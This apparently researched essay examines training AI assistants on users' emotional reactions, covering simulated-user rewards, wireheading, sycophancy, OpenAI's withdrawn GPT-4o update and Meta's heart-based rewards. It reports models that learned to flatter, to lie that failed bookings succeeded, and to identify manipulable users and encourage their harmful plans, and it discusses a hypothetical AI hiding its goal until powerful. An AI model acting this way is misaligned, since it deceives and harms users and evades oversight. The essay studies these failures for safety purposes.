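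### Rewards from simulated feelings

Training a language model on emotional reactions takes far more conversations than most volunteers would complete. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead used a second language model to play the user. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem, a stated goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent or wanting help analysing a dilemma. After each reply, the simulator generates written reasoning about how the character would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

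The researchers used 500 such scenarios to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. On a test with simulated users, its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's score on a standard maths test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. This version wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and a version trained without that step reached only 61.7 on the test with simulated users. During training, the model's replies came to include more praise and more attempts to understand the user's hidden intention, but they rarely gave advice.

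Training with more reserved simulated users produced worse models. Wang and colleagues built a reserved simulator that accepted 33% of the model's approaches, compared with 52% for the original. Even when tested on reserved users, models trained with it scored 44.7, against 59.6 for models trained with the original. The researchers suggest that reserved users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, making simulated users hide their feelings as real people do could make training harder.

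Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, matched the difficulty of practice to the model. They varied how readily simulated users disclosed details, how upset they were and how much they trusted the assistant, then gave the model more practice on the combinations where it succeeded about half the time. This raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, from 53.87 to 79.24 on the same kind of test, 7.23 points more than training with equal practice on every combination. They kept the simulator fixed throughout, because one that changed along with the assistant might become too easy to please, and rising scores would then partly reflect changes in the simulator.

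### What can a simulated emotion stand for?

Wang and colleagues call their emotion rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the character. Anyone can inspect that reasoning, but there is no felt emotion to check it against. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable", since no single reply is the correct one. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) shows how much can depend on the designers' rules. It is instructed to change the user's anger or trust by 1 or 2 points for a token gesture, and by 6 to 8 for a reply that meaningfully shifts the user's stance.

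The simulated users in *RLVER* come from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether the emotion scores were psychologically realistic. It compared the scores with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships between counsellors and clients, and found a correlation of 0.82. However, the ratings came from the language model DeepSeek-V3 rather than from clients. DeepSeek-V3, which was also the default simulator, rated the thoughts that the simulator had written for its characters. The correlation therefore shows that the scores are consistent with those written thoughts, but not that a person in the same situation would feel that way.

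Comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people and 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The models were more cooperative, showed less realistic frustration and rated the service more favourably. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't always more realistic. Customer service is very different from emotional support, but unrealistically mild frustration would be a problem in both.

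The student's sigh raises the question of how a simulated user reacts to an unwelcome answer. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated replies with what real users wrote next in the same conversations. Real users pushed back more when the assistant challenged them. Challenges made much less difference to the study's main simulator, a GPT model, although another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. The main simulator's objections depended more on whether the assistant was wrong. In the thesis example, such a simulator might accept the correction calmly, and training would then not reflect the disappointment a real student would feel.

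A simulated emotion is therefore best seen as a prediction of how a certain kind of person would react. It may still be useful, since language models can estimate valence fairly well when they know a person's situation. But the designers choose which people to simulate, and this affects what the trained model learns. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that 24.6% of *RLVER*'s simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They trained models with different shares of such users, then tested them on Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share made the model 3 to 4 points more likely to tell these people that they weren't in the wrong. The effect was nearly as large for people who explicitly asked for honesty.

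### Emotion as evidence

The idea of learning a hidden goal from evidence predates these experiments. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that very capable AI systems trained to maximise reward would often work against people, because maximising reward isn't a human goal. Dewey proposed *value learners*, which start out uncertain about their goal. They assign probabilities to many possible utility functions, each of which scores every outcome by how good it is, and update those probabilities as they learn more. In *value learners and wireheading*, such a system chooses an action by considering how likely the action makes each possible future and how good that future would be, judged by the beliefs the system would then hold. The designers don't need to know the right utility function, but they must specify what counts as evidence about it.

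*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same approach to reward. Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing the task. The proposed agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function, so it gains nothing from a fake reward.

The thesis example shows why a system that treats emotion as evidence gains nothing by faking that evidence. Suppose the assistant could prevent any sigh by distracting the student with a joke. With emotion as reward, the joke would avoid a penalty of 0.6. With emotion as evidence, the assistant can work out in advance what it would learn without the joke. There is a 62% chance of a sigh, which would lower its confidence to 87%, and a 38% chance of no sigh, which would raise it to 0.36 / 0.38, or 95%. The average, weighted by these chances, is the original 90%. If the joke prevents every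 sigh, silence carries no information and the assistant's confidence also stays at 90%. Telling the joke therefore doesn't raise its expected confidence, and the assistant loses a signal that might have revealed a problem. If the joke really makes the student feel better, it may raise *w*, and that is a legitimate reason to tell it.

This works only if the assistant accounts for how the joke affects the evidence. If it treated silence after a joke like any other silence, every joke would raise its confidence to 95%, and it would have a reason to keep joking.

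Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse such problems in general in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In one example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking would bring more reward because success is easier there. If the child knows that one parent will say "banker" and the other "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. An assistant could similarly influence its goal by asking "Are you happy with this?" only after paying a compliment. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the goal it learns depends only on facts outside the agent's control. The assistant should be able to change how well the student is doing without changing what counts as doing well.

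*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that learn the intended goal directly. Under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. One assumption is that the feedback affects only the agent. A sigh doesn't quite meet this condition, since a friend in the room might hear it and come to help. Seeking information can also cause trouble, as in the paper's example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. An assistant that constantly asked the student how they felt would be a milder version.

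The larger difficulty is specifying P(signals | w, context), the model of how feelings and circumstances produce outward signs. The system never observes *w*, so it can't learn this model by comparing signs with the true value of *w*, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the designer must supply it. Researchers could fit the model to people's own ratings, but it would inherit the errors in those ratings. The model would also need to account for who is watching, since people may mask their displeasure in front of someone important. A wrong model can make the system ignore people's signals as well as misread them. If the designers assumed that students sigh equally often whether or not a reply has served them well, no number of sighs would change the assistant's estimate of *w*.

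The designers also have to define *w*. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that work on value learning often confuses reward (how good or bad an experience feels) with what a person values. The student may hate redoing the analysis but care a lot about getting it right. If *w* is how the student feels this minute, the sigh is strong evidence that the reply lowered it, and an assistant that works perfectly might say the chapter is fine. Using emotion as evidence would then protect against faked signals but still favour false reassurance. If *w* includes having a sound thesis, the sigh is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

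### Emotion as information

Developers can also give a model its aims through written principles, such as being honest and considering the user's long-term interests. In one common approach, people or another model judge which of several replies best follows the principles, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. When the student later uses the model, it receives their words as input, along with the sigh if it accepts sound. These cues affect its internal activity and so its choice of words, but the conversation doesn't retrain it.

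Reading emotion still matters, because a principle such as "be kind without misleading people" is hard to apply without noticing that someone needs kindness. But a misreading has limited consequences. If the assistant mistakes a tired sigh for a disappointed one, it may offer comfort that the student doesn't need, and the student can correct the assistant.

Emotional readings can still influence the model's aims through the judge used in training. In one experiment, Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation. This judge had no access to the score or the user's hidden goal, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Training with 50% approval-seeking users instead of none still made the model 13 percentage points more likely to endorse at-fault authors who had asked for honesty, compared with 17 points when the emotion score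 was the reward. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion scores, probably because the conversations included the users' reactions. A judge applying written principles might also wrongly favour replies that please people. Developers could test for this by hiding the user's reactions from the judge and checking whether its ratings change.

Emotion in the input can also sway a model after training. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six commercial models the same facts with and without expressions of distress. Distress raised their average endorsement of premature decisions from 27.9 to 41.8, as scored by one of the two judging models. Claude Opus showed no significant change.

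### What each design requires

| | Emotion as reward | Emotion as evidence | Emotion as information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers must supply | A reading that rises when the person is better off | A definition of welfare and a model of how it produces signs | Sound aims from another source, and training that keeps them stable when users are upset |
| What the sigh changes | Which replies training favours | The estimate of how well the reply served the student | The tone of the reply and the help offered |
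| Main effect of consistent misreading | The system learns the wrong behaviour | The system makes wrong estimates unless its model allows for the error | The system responds badly in that conversation |

Emotion as reward is the easiest design to build because it needs no theory of welfare, but it depends most on the reading being a good substitute for one. Emotion as evidence can work with a poor emotion reader if the designers know how it fails. For example, a reader that mistakes half of all polite smiles for pleasure can still be useful if the system gives smiles less weight to account for this. Emotion as information can also work with a poor reader, but it leaves developers with the hardest problem, which is getting the aims right without relying on users' reactions.

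The designs can also work together. A model trained to aim at improving the user's welfare could treat a sigh as weak evidence about that welfare. If the student then said, "I'm not upset with you, I just haven't slept", the model could revise its estimate. With emotion as reward, that explanation would make no difference unless the designers had arranged for it to correct the score.

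## What goes wrong when signs of happiness become the goal?

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using human emotion as the reward for superintelligent machines. He defended the idea for years against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI, then gave it up for a reason close to one Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2003. Companies have since trained chatbots on simpler signs of pleasure, such as thumbs-up clicks and heart emojis, so we can now compare the argument with some evidence.

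### From happy faces to smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard argued that fixed laws for robots are too ambiguous to control a machine clever enough to look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict human happiness and act on their predictions.

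Hibbard saw some of the dangers. The deaths of unhappy people might help a machine maximise average happiness, so he suggested a mother's love as the model. A mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give such machines any interests of their own.

Yudkowsky thought the plan would be fatal anyway. Hibbard (2003), in his reply, quoted an email in which Yudkowsky described two ways the machine could meet its goal without doing people any good. It could give people "euphoride", evidently an imaginary drug that makes them euphoric, or replace them with quintillions of tiny mannequins that displayed happiness. Yudkowsky added that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to do such things.

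Hibbard answered that only a crude stimulus-and-response device would behave like this. An intelligent machine would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, freedom and friends, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. He compared the machine to himself, since he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, whereas a machine rewarded only for the sound would have no reason to prefer her to a recording that worked as well.

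In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which such pictures would not fool. He pointed out that he had already revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

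Yudkowsky (2006) thought this confused intelligence with wanting what the programmers want. The AI does not read its code and reject it if the result looks silly, because "The AI *is* the code." While the AI was still weak, it could not make molecular smileys, so nobody would have corrected it for counting them as smiles. Once it could make them, a vast number of smileys would outweigh people's frowns.

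*Magical Categories* gives his argument in more detail. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles as positive examples and a few frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits all these examples, and so does a rule that excludes them, so the examples can't determine which rule the machine will learn. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about an army neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The EEG programs that recognised film clips instead of feelings had a similar problem.

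The essay then argues that Hibbard's plan would fail even with a perfect smile recogniser. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard conceded a different error in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). By then, he had redefined the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction". He now accepted that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument as moot, but the error he admitted resembles the objection about euphoride, which he had dismissed nine years earlier.

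### Which failures would better recognition cure?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about three separate failures, and better recognition helps with them to very different degrees.

*Misclassification* is when the recogniser mistakes something else for happiness, such as a molecular smiley or a nervous grin. The right fix is better recognition, and Hibbard was correct that a good network can tell a smiley from a human face. But high accuracy on ordinary examples may not be enough once a machine is rewarded according to the recogniser's output. Suppose the recogniser is badly wrong about one situation in 10,000. A system that can choose among a million situations will have about 100 of these errors to choose from, and it will favour any that score higher than real happiness. Similarly, when engineers adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score, the result often looks nothing like the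 thing it is supposed to show. The recogniser would have to stay accurate while a capable system was, in effect, searching for its errors.

An *empty display* is a sign of happiness without the feeling, such as a mannequin's smile or a forced smile. A more accurate smile recogniser doesn't help, because the smile is there. A machine that could detect the feeling itself would solve the problem, but its designers would need a way to check whether the feeling was present. Combining private ratings with facial and brain measurements would make an empty display harder to produce.

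*Changing the person* is the failure Hibbard admitted in 2012. A machine could drug people, lower their expectations or make them dependent on praise, and they might then be truly pleased. A system that read feelings perfectly would correctly report that pleasure, so better recognition wouldn't solve the problem. It could make the problem worse by helping the machine learn which changes please people most. Forbidding all such changes would rule out successful treatment for depression, which also makes a person easier to please. Designers would need a standard for which changes are acceptable, and they couldn't use the person's satisfaction afterwards, because the change may have affected that too.

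### Knowing what happiness is and pursuing it

Hibbard's confidence that machines could learn such concepts looks better founded now than it did in 2006. *Magical Categories* mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess by giving it examples of winning and losing games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by training a network on games against itself, although it also searched ahead through possible moves. Today's language models can explain why a wired-up smile isn't happiness, and the emotion vectors in Claude roughly matched people's ratings of pleasantness. Some people therefore argue that Yudkowsky overestimated how hard it would be to teach a machine what we mean by "happy".

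Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made an early version of this argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, suggesting that forming reliable, deep abstractions may be the key to intelligence. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, linked to a reply titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would understand human values. The danger, he argued, was that people would have to set its goals earlier, when it might be clever enough to build more capable successors but not yet able to understand those values.

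Modern networks weaken the point about timing, because they understand happiness fairly well while developers can still retrain them. But a system can know what happiness is and still pursue something else. If a model is rewarded for smiles, training reinforces whatever behaviour produced them, even if the model could explain that the person smiling was miserable.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in their experiment with approval-seeking simulated users. Before training with these users, their model sided with about 34% of the Reddit posters whom other readers had judged to be at fault and 61% of those judged not to be. Training with more approval-seeking users raised both figures. The researchers used signal-detection theory to test whether the model had become worse at telling the groups apart or more inclined to side with posters in general. It separated the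 groups at least as well as before, but it took a poster's side on weaker grounds. Information about fault still affected the model's answers, but training had changed how the model used it.

### Real help against flattery

Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a business that would run out of money within a year. The assistant can point out the problem and help fix it, or it can call the plan brilliant.

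| Reply | Effect on welfare | Displayed pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Real help | +2 | +1 |
| Flattery | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that maximises displayed pleasure will flatter the user, since flattery scores 2 on that measure and help scores 1, while an assistant that maximises welfare will help, since help scores 2 on welfare and flattery scores −1. If the flattery really does delight the user, reading emotions more accurately won't change the first assistant's choice. Flattery is then a mild case of changing the person, because it produces real pleasure by making the user think better of a plan that is still bad.

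Developers could reward both, for instance by scoring each reply as welfare plus *k* times displayed pleasure. Real help then scores 2 + *k* and flattery scores −1 + 2*k*, so flattery wins only if *k* is greater than 3. Many choices are closer than this. Suppose a third reply gives the same advice as real help but plays down the danger, for a welfare of +1.8 and a displayed pleasure of +1.5. It scores higher than real help if *k* is greater than 0.4. A modest reward for displayed pleasure can therefore produce slightly rosy answers even when it is too small to produce outright flattery. Developers also have no direct measure of welfare, so they would have to use another proxy for that part of the total.

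Training doesn't usually switch a model to the highest-scoring reply all at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a common method that rewards a model for high scores but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to:

original probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose the assistant flatters 10% of the time before training, and its reward comes from displayed pleasure, so flattery receives 1 more unit of reward than real help. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7, and the assistant flatters 23% of the time. With β = 3, training multiplies the odds by about 20, and the assistant flatters 69% of the time, so an occasional fault becomes the usual reply.

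Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models, which are programs that learn to predict human preferences, favour agreement in this way. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. On the remaining questions, it made corrections more common. Optimising for human approval can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what people approve of.

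### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a commercial chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the earlier version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

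The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the business-plan example, this would be like increasing *k*. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it didn't report results for the ratings alone, so we can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

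Before the release, several expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of automatic tests generally looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, since it relied on much the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over such problems, even when user trials look good.

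### Training on hearts

Meta published a more controlled test of a similar reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. Its average scores closely tracked the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

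They then trained three versions of a large language model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
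| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had sent unclear messages. The reward model treated a sign that a good conversation was ending as if it had made the conversation good, which is a misclassification that a better reward model could fix.

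The drop in helpfulness doesn't prove that people give hearts to unhelpful replies. Hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and Han and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the limits of training, since more effort spent on one goal leaves less for the others. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, so it would have been a bad guide on its own. The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

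### Manipulating the people it works on

A reward based on users' reactions becomes more dangerous if some users react well to things that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the conversations these users rated highest and lowest. The model had already had safety training and, in most settings, rarely did anything harmful at first.

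Within a few rounds, the model had learned to lie to people whose bookings had failed, telling them the bookings had gone through. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. In a therapy setting, the researchers made only some users *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who tested it on typical users would probably have seen nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

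When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, but the result still suggests that a chatbot's expressions of concern are poor evidence that it cares.

The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. But the result for the 2% requires only a few people to be easily manipulated. Later work found that the danger depends on the situation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of different sizes in three of these settings, with half the users gameable, and measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with the others.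 In therapy, this difference tended to shrink as model size increased (a rank correlation of −0.84). It tended to grow with model size when users asked for general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72).

One reason for the reversal seems to be that the therapy setting stated the user's vulnerability outright, while in the other two settings the model had to infer it from how the person wrote. Larger models may be better at inferring this. The therapist's role may also have triggered the models' safety training. All 11 models were fairly small and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems.

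Williams and colleagues' model singled out susceptible users, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model became more lenient with everyone, probably because it usually couldn't tell which users wanted approval. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model sided with the approval-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Better emotion recognition could have a similar effect if it helps a model work out who will reward flattery. The model would then flatter the people most open to it even more, while sparing those who want honesty.

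Some publicly released models have a similar fault. Zhang and colleagues tested six models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than their original versions to side with at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. For one, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. These models also differed from their originals in other ways, so the empathy training may not be the only cause.

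### Mitigations that helped, and some that didn't

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but otherwise did little, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but not always. In the booking scenario, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. But the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination, which the filter had more trouble catching.

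Giving users' reactions less weight is simple and helps somewhat. Meta's moderate version gained hearts without the repeated goodbyes, though it still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Changing whose reactions count can also help. When Zhang and colleagues removed the approval-seekers from training, their main model sided with at-fault posters about as often as it had before training. A company can do this with simulated users, but it can't easily tell which of its real customers privately want approval.

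Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 1 would cancel flattery's advantage and keep flattery at its original 10%. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model rewarded for pleasing users might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

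Eshuijs and colleagues found that a model keeps some of the protection its earlier safety training gave it when it learns only from its own replies, because training can't reinforce a harmful reply that the model never produces. This protection disappeared when they trained the model on replies from other sources.

The most encouraging result comes from asking for feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' full details. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a feature they needed scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option. When customers rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but their scores fell steadily and eventually became negative.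 The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

The researchers then collected the customers' ratings after simulating what happened when they used their purchases. Satisfaction and results now improved together. The chatbot could still raise a customer's hopes, but this did not improve its ratings, because its claims had no effect on how the product performed. A study with human participants also found better results and higher satisfaction with this method. The chatbot also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although the researchers had trained it only on shopping.

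Delayed feedback works well here because there is a definite answer to whether a television has 8K resolution. The outcome of a career change or a divorce is much harder to simulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related difficulty in training models to promote well-being. People may want something in the moment that they would not choose after reflection, which is also a problem for value learning.

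Delayed feedback also doesn't solve the problem Hibbard identified in 2012. The shopping chatbot couldn't change what its customers needed, so a bad purchase still disappointed them. A companion chatbot that people talk to every day for years might gradually change what they hope to get from their friends, their work and the chatbot itself. If it lowered those hopes, they could look back on the results and sincerely give it the highest rating.

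## Is a pleased user a well-served user?

An AI assistant that could read pleasure and displeasure perfectly would still need to know how pleasure relates to *welfare*, meaning how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted their answers into three kinds of theory, a division most later writers have kept.

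### What makes a life go well?

Hedonism holds that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of displeasure. The best argument for it is that it seems impossible to benefit someone without ever making a difference to how their life feels. A friendship or a cure is good for people largely because of the enjoyment or relief it brings, and without any of that, it is hard to say what they have gained.

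A system that detected pleasure perfectly would be most useful if hedonism is true. But even a hedonist wouldn't want an assistant to maximise pleasure at each moment, because hedonists care about the total over a whole life. Suppose a hard course lowers a student's pleasure by 2 units a day for 100 days, then raises it by 0.1 units a day for the next 30 years. The student loses 200 units and gains about 1,100. Yet the system would correctly detect displeasure on all 100 days, and an assistant that acted on those readings would advise the student to give up.

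Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They explain why good lives differ so much, since a monk and a nightclub owner can both have what they want. They also allow for people who care about more than their own feelings, such as a patient who would rather hear a grim diagnosis than be comfortably misled.

Desires can be manufactured, which is a problem for the view that satisfying them makes a person's life go better. Parfit imagines offering someone a lifetime's free supply of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Each dose would satisfy that desire, yet hardly anyone thinks the addict's life would go better. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if well informed, or their desires about their life as a whole. On these versions, a chatbot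 doesn't benefit people by making them crave its company and then supplying it.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Pleasure is usually on the list too. The best argument for these theories comes from people whose desires have shrunk to fit their circumstances. Someone brought up to expect no schooling may be content without being able to read and still be worse off for it. Hibbard feared in 2012 that a machine might make people easier to satisfy, which could produce the same kind of contentment.

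Critics ask who decides what goes on the list. They also doubt that something can be good for a person who would never care about it, however much that person learned. An assistant working from a list might keep urging a happy user to take up philosophy.

### The experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was really happening. If only feelings mattered, a well-programmed life in the tank would be at least as good for you as any other. Most people don't think so, and Nozick concludes that we want to do things and be a certain kind of person as well as to have the experiences.

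One reply is that people may be attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by reversing the story. Students imagined learning that they were already in the machine and could either stay or return to reality. The share who chose to stay was 87% when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 46% when the story gave no details. So attachment to the familiar probably explains part of the reluctance to plug in. But about half the students given no details would still have left a life they knew for an unknown real one, which is hard to explain if they cared only about how their lives felt.

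Hedonists also reply that people don't always choose what is good for them. Someone may refuse the machine because their children need them, or because they value truth more than their own good. This weakens any argument based on people's choices, but a harder case is that of two people who each believe that their partner loves them, when one is wrong and will never find out. If their lives feel exactly the same, hedonists must say that both are equally well off. Some accept this and suggest that we resist it only because we can't help imagining the mistaken person finding out.

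The flattered user with the failing business plan is in a similar position until the money runs out. The flattery is bad for this user by hedonism's standard too, because it leads to misery. The theories differ on flattery that nobody discovers, such as telling an amateur poet who will never publish that the poems are superb.

### Displeasure that people endorse

People put up with the displeasure of hard study for what comes later, but many don't see grief as a means to anything. A widow might well refuse a pill that would end her grief overnight, even if it left her memories intact and had no side effects. A desire theorist can say that she doesn't want to stop grieving yet, and a list theorist can say that grief is part of having loved someone. A hedonist has to say that she would be better off taking the pill, unless the grief does some good that the pill would prevent.

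Even an assistant that recognised her misery perfectly wouldn't know what to do about it. Asking her would help, since she may accept the sadness but want the sleepless nights to stop. But her answer wouldn't always settle the matter. People with severe depression sometimes say they deserve to feel as they do, and few of us would take that as a reason not to help them.

Friends cause some of this useful displeasure. In Laine Perfas's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), a Harvard podcast, the psychologist Anat Perry says that people sometimes need a friend to tell them they were wrong and should apologise. This is unpleasant to hear, but Perry thinks such criticism is how we grow socially and morally, and that a chatbot which always takes our side doesn't provide it.

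### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments on sycophantic advice support part of Perry's worry. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

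Those who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet users of the endorsing version rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

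The comparison was with an AI that disapproved, so criticism may explain some of the difference by making people contrite. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. No one knows who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right to feel reassured. This is less of a problem in the other two experiments, which found larger effects, because participants there imagined themselves as the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute.

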